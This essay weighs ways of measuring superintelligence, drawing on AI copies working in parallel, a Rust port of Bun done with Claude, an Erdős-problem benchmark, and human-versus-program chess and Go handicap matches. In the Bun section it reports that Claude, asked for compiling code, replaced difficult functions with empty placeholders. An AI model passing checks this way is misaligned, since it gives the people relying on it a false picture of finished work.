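If 90% of a job can be divided among copies of a worker, even an unlimited number of copies can finish it at most ten times as fast as the original. Ten copies would be just over five times as fast. If each copy also thought 100 times faster than the original, and the remaining 10% of the job were thinking, they could finish up to 1,000 times as fast. But the limit stays at ten if that 10% is spent waiting for cells to grow.

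Amdahl's law describes a single job of fixed size. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. If a thousand copies spend 90% of their time on work they can share, they do about 900 times as much as one copy would in the same time. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems, and copies could work on different ones without waiting for each other. A collective can therefore be very productive and still take a long time to solve any one problem.

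In practice, dividing work among more workers makes it harder to coordinate. Sixty-four workers form 2,016 pairs, and any pair may need to exchange information or may undo each other's work. At some point, an extra worker can delay everyone. AI systems might have less trouble with this than people do. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so a company would need fewer layers of management.

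Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how much identical AI systems can add to each other's abilities when they work as a group. Human organisations benefit both from dividing the work and from employing people who know different things. A thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake, which a vote among them wouldn't expose. The researchers also observe that today's groups of AI systems often gain more from working in parallel than from specialising.

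### The port of Bun

A software project from 2026 shows what copies of an AI model can do when the work divides well. Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to convert it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which automatically prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did this in 11 days with Anthropic's model Claude. The original had 535,496 lines of code, and he estimates that three engineers who already knew it would have needed about a year.

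Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's published prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he is not a neutral judge, but others can check that the result works. In July, the software developer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which suggests that the new Bun was already running on its users' computers.

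Sumner spent three hours working with Claude on a guide to translating Zig into Rust, tried it out on three files, and then started on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and another made the corrections. About two minutes in, the copies began to interfere with each other. One put unfinished changes into temporary storage, another took changes out, and a third ran a command that discards them. Sumner banned the commands responsible and divided the copies among four separate working folders. Later, when he asked for code that would compile (pass the checks needed to turn it into a working program), Claude replaced some of the difficult functions with empty placeholders.

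At their peak, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The finished version added about a million lines, which would have taken 13 hours at that rate, but the port took about 264 hours. Much of the remaining time went on fixing some 16,000 compiler errors and then whatever failed Bun's tests.

Most of the port's speed seems to have come from having many copies that could work around the clock, rather than from how fast each one worked. If all 64 had run throughout, they would have put in nearly 17,000 hours, compared with about 6,000 for three engineers in an ordinary working year. On those figures, a copy got less done per hour than an engineer would have, even though it wrote code much faster. The comparison is rough, since it depends on Sumner's estimate and some copies were probably idle part of the time.

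The task also suited the copies unusually well. The old code specified what the new code had to do, and the copies could translate most of it file by file. Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million checks, worked equally well on either version. Even so, Sumner's team later found and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced. Deciding what a new program should do is much harder to divide among 64 workers, and they would have no existing test suite to check their work against.

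### Quality

Quality is the hardest of Bostrom's three forms to define because it can't be measured directly. Researchers can time a machine or count its copies, but they have to infer the quality of its thinking from what it achieves, and a slower or less capable mind might achieve the same with more time or help. The definition also depends heavily on the words "in practice". If Deutsch is right that people can in principle understand whatever can be understood, then a human mind running fast enough could eventually do anything a quality superintelligence could.

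Bostrom argues that the quality of thinking matters by comparing humans with other animals. Small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have skills that no group of apes has, so he concludes that humans owe much of their success to better brains and can't owe it all to large societies. However, even a small band inherits its language, tools and techniques from thousands of generations, so its skills also depend on a very large collective. But apes also grow up among experienced adults and learn far less from them, so the human ability to use such an inheritance still needs explaining.

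To isolate quality, an experimenter would have to give two minds the same task, tools, time and number of helpers, then see whether one still did better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, did something close to this with different models. Its test uses 68 problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose problems he considered difficult and important. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean.

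Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none. Epoch AI later let Astra try those two problems again. Counting every attempt, it solved one six times out of six and the other four times out of four, always for less than $300. Astra therefore seems to have been reliably ahead on these two problems at this budget, though a difference of two successes alone might have been luck.

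Epoch AI also gave Astra larger budgets and varied its set-up. Astra solved three more problems this way, for between $363 and $1,384 per solution. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed. The total cost was over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test, and most of it went on failed attempts. These trials were too unsystematic to show how quickly the number of solutions rises with spending.

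Even the original test doesn't completely separate better thinking from cheaper thinking. The four unsuccessful models used up their budgets, and nobody knows whether they would have succeeded with more money. Because the models' prices differ, $300 also buys more computing from some than from others.

The requirement to use Lean means that a model may also find a correct argument but fail to turn it into code, so Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) warn in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the scores may substantially understate mathematical ability. In an earlier OpenAI result, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that a small change to a known method is sometimes enough to solve a famous problem. Experts can take a long time to determine whether a solution contains a new idea.

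The scores also went out of date within weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. The 17 can't be compared directly with Astra's two because OpenAI was not working within Epoch AI's budget, but they show that AI systems could solve many of the problems Astra failed to solve.

A model that thinks better in one field may not do so in another. In September, Epoch AI's *AI in math* ranked Astra first on an index of mathematical benchmarks but behind Claude Fable 5.1 on a software engineering index, by 164 points to 167. Claude Fable 5 solved none of the Erdős problems, though a pre-release version of it had done much of the work on Bun.

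### What computers can do that brains can't

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers become more powerful.

| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Faster input and output | A language model can take in several books in seconds |
| Faster internal processing | More computing power can speed up each step of reasoning or run more steps at once |
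| More working memory and better recall | A system can keep far more in mind than a person and memorise large parts of the internet |
| Independence from particular hardware | A system can move to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps while it is running |
| Perfect copying | An operator can duplicate, pause or restore a system, including everything it has learned |
| Rapid sharing of experience | Many copies can learn from what one of them has done |

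Most of these advantages belong under speed or numbers. A larger working memory comes closest to better thinking, because it might let a machine notice a connection between facts that no person could keep in mind together. But remembering more facts doesn't ensure better ideas about them.

Genewein and colleagues also describe a possible limit on quality, which they call the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mainly from human writing, so they start with concepts that people have already formed. They may be able to recombine these concepts but not invent fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but limited to what people knew before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity.

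The example doesn't clearly separate machines from people. No human could have reached general relativity just by reading what was available before Newton either. People needed more than two centuries of new mathematics and observation, and the imagined model can't make observations. A fairer test would let the machine run experiments, but nobody yet knows whether it would then form the necessary concepts. If it couldn't, individual machines might never think much better than people, but they could still be faster and far more numerous.

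### Growth in effective compute

All six advantages depend on computing power, or "compute". Better algorithms also help, because they get the same result from fewer calculations. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying computing power by the gains in efficiency. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends over roughly the past decade. The computing power that a dollar buys has risen by about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware by about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3 times. Together these give

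1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which they round down to 10. If the trends held for another ten years, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10^10, or ten billion. For every copy of an AI system that can run today, its owners could then run more copies than there are people.

Genewein and colleagues consider tenfold growth a conservative estimate but stress that the true rate could be much higher or lower. Small errors in the yearly rate compound into large differences over the decade. Growth of 8 times a year would give a factor of about one billion, while 12 times a year would give about 62 billion.

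The spending trend looks the least likely to last. If spending kept growing 2.5 times a year, a company that spends $1 billion a year on hardware now would spend about $9.5 trillion a year ten years from now, close to a third of the current annual output of the United States. Genewein and colleagues therefore also consider what would happen without this growth. They estimate that better hardware and algorithms would still make a fixed amount of AI work at least four times cheaper each year, or about a million times cheaper after ten years. Developers might use some of these savings for research or for larger models that cost more to run, rather than for more copies of today's systems.

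A ten-billionfold increase in effective compute doesn't make a machine ten billion times more capable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord said that halving a model's remaining error has taken about a million times more computing power. If that continued, a ten-billionfold increase would reduce the error by a little over two-thirds. The practical improvement could be large or small, since a modest fall in average error can make the difference between failing at a task and succeeding. The improvement could come sooner if AI systems speed up AI research.

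The growth would most predictably increase the number of copies, because running more of them requires no new discovery. This wouldn't make any copy cleverer, but Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. Such a group could far outperform any human organisation on work that divides well. But if a tenth of a job can't be divided, ten billion copies would finish it at most ten times as fast as one.

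## What chess and Go show about very large gaps

Chess and Go programs have been far ahead of every human for years, so people can study a very large gap directly. Both sides play by the same rules and see the whole board, and nobody disputes the result. Players can also measure a gap with ratings or handicaps.

### The Elo formula

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess players use. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. His formula predicts the stronger player's average score, E, from that player's lead in rating points, d:

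E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Lead in rating points | Stronger player's average score | Ratio of the two players' scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.909 | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 0.990 | 100 to 1 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 1,000 to 1 |

Each extra 400 points multiplies the ratio by ten. To estimate a lead from actual results, players can turn the formula round:

d = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E))

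Match results don't measure very large gaps well. A player who is 1,200 points behind averages one point in a thousand games, so a 100-game match would probably end 100–0, which the rating formula converts into an infinite lead. Rating lists avoid the problem by using players in between. If A is 600 points ahead of B, and B is 600 ahead of C, the list puts A 1,200 ahead of C even if A and C never meet. This assumes that anyone who beats B heavily will beat C even more heavily, which is roughly true of human players but can be badly wrong for programs.

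### Why ratings have a ceiling

Perfect play is play that no one could improve on. Most experts think that a perfectly played game of chess ends in a draw, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, anyone who avoids every losing mistake can draw with a perfect player, which limits how far ahead the perfect player can get. Suppose the human champion drew one game in ten against a perfect player and lost the rest. The perfect player would score 95%, a lead of only 512 Elo points. If the champion drew half the games and lost the rest, the lead would be 191.

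Any careful player can always draw at noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence would have the same rating as a bright ten-year-old.

The best chess programs may already be close to perfect play. In *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, a forum thread about the final of a championship for chess programs, Blass (2026) lists recent results, in which the loser has usually scored between 41 and 48 points out of 100. The latest final ended 59–41, a gap of about 63 rating points. These close scores could mean that both programs play almost perfectly, or only that they are about equally good.

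Go has no draws under the usual scoring, so one side must have a winning strategy from the start. Skill at Go still has a ceiling, because a player who has that side and never makes a move that gives up the win would beat anyone.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

A weaker player can be sure of losing without knowing how it will happen. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge faced a version of this problem early in his career when he tried to write about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his recollection that the editor John Campbell rejected the story, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Lem later faced the same limit with Golem, because he had to come up with all of Golem's ideas himself.

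In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have predicted all its moves unaided. They could have predicted some, since even a beginner can see an obvious recapture.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky points out that a weak player trying to guess Kasparov's moves would make the same guesses for a lesser grandmaster. He argues that believing Kasparov is the better player therefore means predicting the result. The game could finish in any of a vast number of positions, and the weak player expects one in which Kasparov has won. Similarly, a passenger in an unfamiliar city can't predict which way a friend will turn at each junction, but can be confident that the friend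 will get them to the airport.

Arbital clarifies the point with an imaginary machine called RandomBlue. Before each move, an observer estimates how likely Deep Blue would be to make each possible move, and RandomBlue picks one at random with those probabilities. The observer can predict both machines' moves equally well, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes an unexpected move, the observer has probably missed something, whereas an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

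We can expect the stronger player to win only if the game leaves room for greater skill to matter and the weaker player doesn't start with too large an advantage. Noughts and crosses leaves no such room, because an ordinary adult already knows the best moves. In chess, Kasparov probably wouldn't beat a lesser grandmaster if he started without his queen.

### Playing without a knight, a rook or a queen

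People have found it hard to judge how large a handicap is too large. Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program that learned by playing against itself, and volunteers have developed versions that start with one or more pieces missing. The table gives some of their results. "3 min + 2 s" means the human has three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move.

| Human side | Leela's handicap | Human's time | Result for the humans |
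|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 6 wins, 2 losses, 2 draws |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 2 wins, 14 losses, 2 draws |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 1 win, 6 losses, 7 draws |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | 60 min + 30 s | 2 wins, 1 loss, 5 draws |
| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Lost 8.5–0.5 |
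| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 5 wins, 18 losses, 8 draws |
| Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | Queen, in return for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | Won 20–14 |

All the named players are grandmasters, and Caruana was ranked second in the world when he played. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports the results for Navara and Liang and describes their ratings as almost identical. Navara faced an ordinary Leela network, while Liang faced one trained specially for handicap games. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports the Lenderman match, which was also against a special network. A handicap result therefore reflects both how well a program exploits human mistakes and how well it plays ordinary chess.

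The human's thinking time makes a large difference. Benjamin, a former United States champion, narrowly won his slow match. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the handicap versions, reported in a forum exchange with Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, that Caruana scored half a point from nine fast games the day after Benjamin's match ended.

The Jerusalem event is the most careful test because it offered prize money and gave the players up to an hour and a half each, plus extra time for every move. Leela played without a rook, in up to 12 games at once, and spent far less time on its moves than its opponents could. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that it still scored 22 points out of 31, an average of 0.71, which corresponds to a lead of 155 points under the Elo formula. Its opponents' average rating was 2,166,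 so its performance rating was 2,321, about the strength of a FIDE Master, the title two below grandmaster.

In fast games against players from the world's top 50, with the same handicap, Leela's performance rating was 2,909. The report from Jerusalem attributes the difference of about 600 points from Leela's rating there mainly to the human players' thinking time. This may slightly overstate the effect of thinking time, because Leela also achieves higher performance ratings against stronger opponents. Its rating against the titled players in Jerusalem was 2,417, which would reduce the difference to about 490.

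The match in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight was part of a public challenge that offered $300 to the first strong titled player to score more than half over 30 games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games with the longer time limit. Only Xiong won more games than he lost, and he had a losing record on his first day.

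Casual online games probably make the handicap versions look stronger than they are. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of such games, suggests that people stop playing once they start to win regularly, and that Leela's quick replies tempt them to hurry. One commenter adds that people may resign too easily in games that don't affect their ratings.

### What extra material does to a gap in skill

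Extra material gives the weaker player a lead but doesn't improve their moves, so the lead gradually shrinks, and they win if the game ends before it runs out. In the Jerusalem games that Leela started without a rook, everyone who beat it scored at least 97% for accuracy when another program checked their moves. Some people lost with 90–92%, because Leela kept the position complicated until those players overlooked something. Humans won five games by finding ways to simplify the position.

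An extra knight at the start of a game isn't worth a fixed number of rating points. It is worth more to a player who can hold on to the advantage or who has time to think. Beginners give away pieces so often that an extra knight may hardly matter, but between perfect players, an extra queen would almost certainly decide every game.

Larger handicaps can also make less difference than people expect. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost a fast match 14–2 when Leela started without a knight, then lost another 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. Nakamura was surprised that the rook hadn't helped him more. But no amount of skill can overcome some handicaps. A lone king can't give checkmate, so even a perfect player with only a king could never do better than draw.

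### How many stones from God?

The gradual loss of a lead is easier to follow in Go, where players measure the lead in points. They take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. In a handicap game, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board.

Before strong programs existed, Go players had a saying that a top professional would need a three-stone handicap to play against God. In *3 stones handicap against AI* (2019), a forum discussion, a strong British amateur suggested that professionals are "4 stones from God and 6 stones from the Devil". Here God plays perfectly, and the Devil is an AI trained to exploit human mistakes.

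An imperfect player could give a human a bigger handicap than a perfect player could. With enough stones against it, a perfect player would see that every move loses against perfect replies, as a contributor to *How much stronger can AI be?* points out. If it cares only about winning and assumes perfect replies, it has no reason to prefer the move most likely to confuse a human. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains Leela's style with a simpler case, rock-paper-scissors. Someone who chooses at random can't be beaten in the long run, but won't come out ahead either, even against an opponent who always plays rock.

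Actual games suggest that the gap is at least two stones. The International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P* reports that Fine Art, a program made by the Chinese company Tencent, won 30 of 34 games in which it gave professionals two stones. The players it beat included Ke Jie, who had been the world's top player. The games were casual, though, and the professionals had little time for each move.

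In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo, the leading free Go program, 2–1 in a serious three-game match in which he had a two-stone head start. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, reports that Shin thought three stones would give him the advantage. Before the match, others had suggested he might need six, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

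Two stones are worth about 18 points. In the first game Shin lost that lead and was nearly 29 points behind when he resigned, so he gave up about 47 points. KataGo's unusual first move, which Shin thought was a one-point mistake, made a month of preparation useless. In the second game he gave up about 14 points and won by 4.5. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes how he followed a known sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. In the third game he gave up about seven points and won by 11.5.

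Three games are too few to establish how many stones Shin needs. He would have had about a 3% chance of winning the match if KataGo's real chance of winning each game was 90%, and a 22% chance if it was 70%. Shin said he wasn't confident that he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

The conditions also helped him. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. The Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed in *go lives*, thinks the organisers also turned down some of the features that make KataGo aggressive in handicap games. So the estimates of three, four or six stones against the strongest possible opponent are still guesses.

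### Positions where a perfect player exists

No known player plays full-size chess or Go perfectly, but people have solved some simpler positions. A game or position is solved when someone has a strategy that guarantees the best possible result whatever the opponent does. Programmers have solved every ordinary chess ending with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

Computers build chess endgame tablebases by working backwards. The computer first lists every position in which one side is checkmated. It then adds the positions from which the winner can move into one of these, and those in which every move the loser can make leads to a position already marked as won for the other side. It repeats these steps until it can't add any more. All the remaining positions are draws. The resulting table is enormous and gives the outcome of every position, and usually a best move.

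In one chess ending, a queen and knight face a rook, bishop and knight, and the stronger side needs more than 500 moves just to win a piece or otherwise reach a simpler ending. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé played through a shorter win, of more than 240 moves, and compared it to having the meaning of life revealed in Estonian. He thought a grandmaster would understand it no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

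No mind, however advanced, could play these positions better than the table. But the table can't win a drawn position against perfect play. It also contains no explanation of its moves. A beginner with a copy can play the ending as well as the table, so the gap between that beginner and Krabbé's grandmaster comes entirely from equipment.

Go is much harder to solve. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says that the largest board with a full proof is 5×5, or possibly 5×6. People had been analysing the 7×7 board since at least the 1990s, but KataGo still found a surprising move that seems to gain Black one more point. On the 9×9 board, it kept changing its preferred moves and refuting its own play. A program can evidently be much better than any human and still be far from perfect.

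### A trap that humans can see

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues looked for mistakes in KataGo by training a second program solely to beat it. According to the summary in *Analysing KataGo* (2024), the attacking program won more than 99% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, and more than 97% when KataGo looked ahead to some extent. The attacking program could win even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move.

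The attacker beat KataGo without being good at Go in general. It lets KataGo surround one of its groups with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. *Game analysis*, the research team's commentary on one game, says a human could easily see and avoid the trap. In that game, the attacker's early moves were so weak that a human opponent would also have had a large advantage.

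Wu thinks KataGo has learned rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for groups that form a loop. For example, players often judge whether an enclosed space (an "eye") will protect a group by counting how many of its corners the opponent holds, but this can give the wrong answer when the group forms a loop. Such groups are rare in the games KataGo plays against itself, so it has few chances to learn the exception, which people usually grasp after a few examples.

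Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned to set the trap without a computer's help. *Human games* reports that he beat the strongest program then available on a popular Go server in 14 of 15 games. Based on those results alone, the Elo formula would put him 458 points ahead of it. He then beat it after giving it a nine-stone handicap, although a top human with nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone.

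These results show that ratings can be badly misleading when skill doesn't fit on a single scale. The attacking program beats KataGo, KataGo beats every professional, and a competent human can beat the attacking program. Handicaps can mislead in the same way. Shin needed about two stones to compete with KataGo, while Pelrine could give nine stones to a program built on it and still win.

KataGo's developers have tried to remove the weakness. According to *Early adversarial training*, since December 2022 they have started about one in a thousand of KataGo's training games from positions in which the trap is already under way. The new versions learned to beat the original attacker, but researchers trained the attacker further until it began to win again. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a later attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo.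 After the developers added that attacker's games to the training, another won 56% against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

The defence has therefore made the trap harder to set but hasn't eliminated it. Wu says KataGo now judges the vast majority of these positions correctly, but nobody knows how to make a neural network fully reliable on them. Shin doesn't seem to have used the trap, and accounts of the match describe very good conventional play.

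### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so it could have developed ideas that no human had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to people. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to distinct ways of playing, and kept those that seemed new compared with human games and that they could teach to another chess network. For each one, they chose positions in which the idea determined the best move.

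Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions of the same types. All four improved. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero has knowledge that humans lacked but can understand.

This is good evidence that part of the gap is in knowledge, but it can't show that all of it is, because Schut and colleagues had discarded any idea they couldn't teach to another network. Four people is also a very small sample, and getting better at certain puzzles is far easier than playing as well as AlphaZero.

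Go players have run a much larger, if less controlled, experiment by studying with AI for ten years. The professional Park Jung-sang told The Korea Times that without this study, even three stones would have been difficult for a human. Morse points out that Shin had learned his 50-move sequence in the second game from KataGo's own analysis.

Morse thinks that Shin was the better calculator in the match. In his view, KataGo's advantage was in judging which of two quite different positions was better when both looked good. If he is right, the remaining gap is in a skill that players can partly learn from examples but can't reduce to rules. Nobody knows how much of that gap further study would close.

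### From the board to open-ended tasks

Yudkowsky's airport passenger can predict the destination only because they know where the driver wants to go. The rules of chess define the goal for every player, but people may not know what an advanced machine is trying to achieve, in which case they can't predict its actions or the result. Arbital argues that they could still infer some things about it. For example, if people found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, they could guess that it moved electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for.

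Luck matters more outside chess and Go. *Playing in the dark*, an essay about decisions under uncertainty, uses the example of poker, in which players can't see each other's cards. It estimates a strong professional's edge over a competent player at about 5% of the money wagered, and says that luck outweighs skill over fewer than roughly 100,000 hands. Investors and generals never get that many trials. Over a short period, a far more capable mind might therefore do only slightly better than they do, or even worse, and nobody could tell from the results how large the gap was.

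In many other activities, an advantage in resources can make up for a gap in skill, and it usually lasts longer if the weaker side can keep things simple, as Shin did by filling a quarter of the board with moves he already knew. But chess players can't add squares to the board or bring in new pieces, while in business or war the stronger side may be able to do something its opponent hadn't realised was possible. A lead that looks as safe as an extra queen may therefore not be safe. The ceiling on performance may also be much higher, since nobody knows what perfect performance would be in medicine or engineering.

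Programs also had an unusually good way to become superhuman at these games, because they could play against themselves millions of times and see who won each game. A machine can't run an economy a million times to see which policies work, and a simulation would be only as accurate as its builders' understanding of the economy. Gaps as large as the one in Go may take much longer to appear in fields like economic policy, though writing software is closer to a board game when a test can check the result.

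Weaknesses like KataGo's could appear in any system that learns mainly from common cases, and KataGo's search didn't protect it. But Wang and colleagues found the trap by letting their program play a fixed copy of KataGo many times, with no consequences when it lost. People could look for a more capable machine's weaknesses in the same way if they had a copy of it, but they would have no chance to practise if they first met it in a conflict they couldn't risk losing.

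## Measuring a gap across many kinds of task

Chess players can express a gap in skill as a single number because they all play the same game and agree on who won. A claim that a machine is generally far ahead of people covers thousands of tasks, from diagnosing an illness to drafting a contract, and most have no agreed scoring method. Researchers have tried ranking the machine among people, comparing it with whole organisations, averaging its performance over every possible task, and giving it tests. Most of these methods work best below human level and become unreliable or impossible to apply not far above it.

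### Ranking a machine among people

Ranks are useful because they mean the same thing for every task. A surgeon and a translator, for example, can both be the best in a thousand. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, uses ranks to define superintelligence in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Under this definition, a system is superintelligent when, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

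Nobody can double a lead in percentiles, because someone at the 99.9th percentile has only 0.1 left above them. The group therefore converts a percentile, p, into a number of standard deviations above the median, s:

s = Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(s) is the share of a bell curve that lies below s, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. The median is at 0, the 84th percentile at about 1 and the 97.7th at about 2. The rule for superintelligence (ASI) is then

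s(ASI) − s(best) = 2 × [s(best) − s(median)]

Since the median is at 0, a superintelligence is three times as far above it as the best human. If the best human at some task is one in 1,000, that person is at 3.09 and a superintelligence is at 9.27, a level that about one person in 10^20 would reach. Roughly 117 billion people have ever lived, so finding one such person would take a population nearly a billion times as large. The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by imagining that we could keep sampling people forever from the process that produced the real ones, for example from parallel Earths.

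The number 9.27 therefore comes from the bell curve, not from anything anyone could observe. It is also a poor measure of how much better the machine would be. If men's heights followed the curve exactly, with an average of 176 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, a man 9.27 standard deviations above average would be about 2.4 metres tall, only 37% taller than average. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, reached 2.72 metres, which the curve would make rarer than one in 10^40. He grew so tall because of a pituitary disorder, which the curve doesn't describe. Machines are also produced by a different process from people, so there is little reason to expect the human curve to describe them.

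The threshold for superintelligence also rises with the number of people who take up the task. If the best human is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, a superintelligence has to reach 14.26 standard deviations above the median, or about one in 5 × 10^45. To keep the threshold from depending on how popular a profession is, the AI Futures Project defines the median professional as the person who would be in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, an American university entrance exam, had trained for the job. This makes the definition fairer but adds another hypothetical population.

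### Comparing a machine with an organisation

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework from Google DeepMind researchers, also began with percentiles. It graded systems by the percentage of skilled adults they could match or beat: at least 50% for "competent", 90% for "expert", 99% for "virtuoso" and 100% for "superhuman". It graded breadth separately, so a chess program could be superhuman but narrow. But a program slightly better than the best person and one vastly better would both be "superhuman", because there is no percentile above 100.

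In their 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues say a superintelligence must outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks that interest people. For example, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years, using only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less, so with 20,000 experts, it would have to outdo 200,000 person-years of work in at most a year.

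The 2010 limit keeps the human standard fixed. Without it, the standard would rise as people's tools improved, and a group with unlimited technology could always match a superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues also considered defining a superintelligence as a system that does no better with human help than without it. They rejected this definition partly because it could be much harder to meet, since people might still be able to contribute something to a system far more capable than they are.

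Comparing a system with groups also accounts for the advantage of numbers, which ranking it among individuals does not. Many copies of a system that only equals the best human could together meet DeepMind's standard, even though no single copy would outperform that person.

But nobody is going to isolate 20,000 experts for ten years with old computers, so people have to compare machines with what research fields have already achieved. By that comparison, Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis arguably meets the group standard for one problem. Even that is uncertain, because thousands of mathematicians never worked on the problem together, and one success doesn't show that Claude would meet the standard on virtually all tasks.

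### Averaging over every possible task

A measure that didn't mention humans at all could avoid these problems. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions of intelligence by psychologists and summed up what they had in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

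Here π is the agent, which is anything that acts, such as a program or a person. An environment, μ, is a situation that responds to the agent's actions and sometimes gives it a reward, as a game does. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in one of them.

The remaining term is the weight given to each environment. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits. Without weights that shrink like this, the sum over infinitely many environments could be infinite.

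Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also produces those four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward people for preferring simple rules. *Universal Intelligence* extends this to every environment, so an agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average.

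Under this formula, Deep Blue would get a very low score, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that records which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one would score higher. The highest possible score belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI, which considers every computable environment it might be in, weighs them by simplicity and by what it has observed, and chooses the action with the best expected result. Genewein and colleagues point out that even AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in each environment, only the highest weighted average. It begins without knowing which environment it is in, so even the top score is well short of omniscience.

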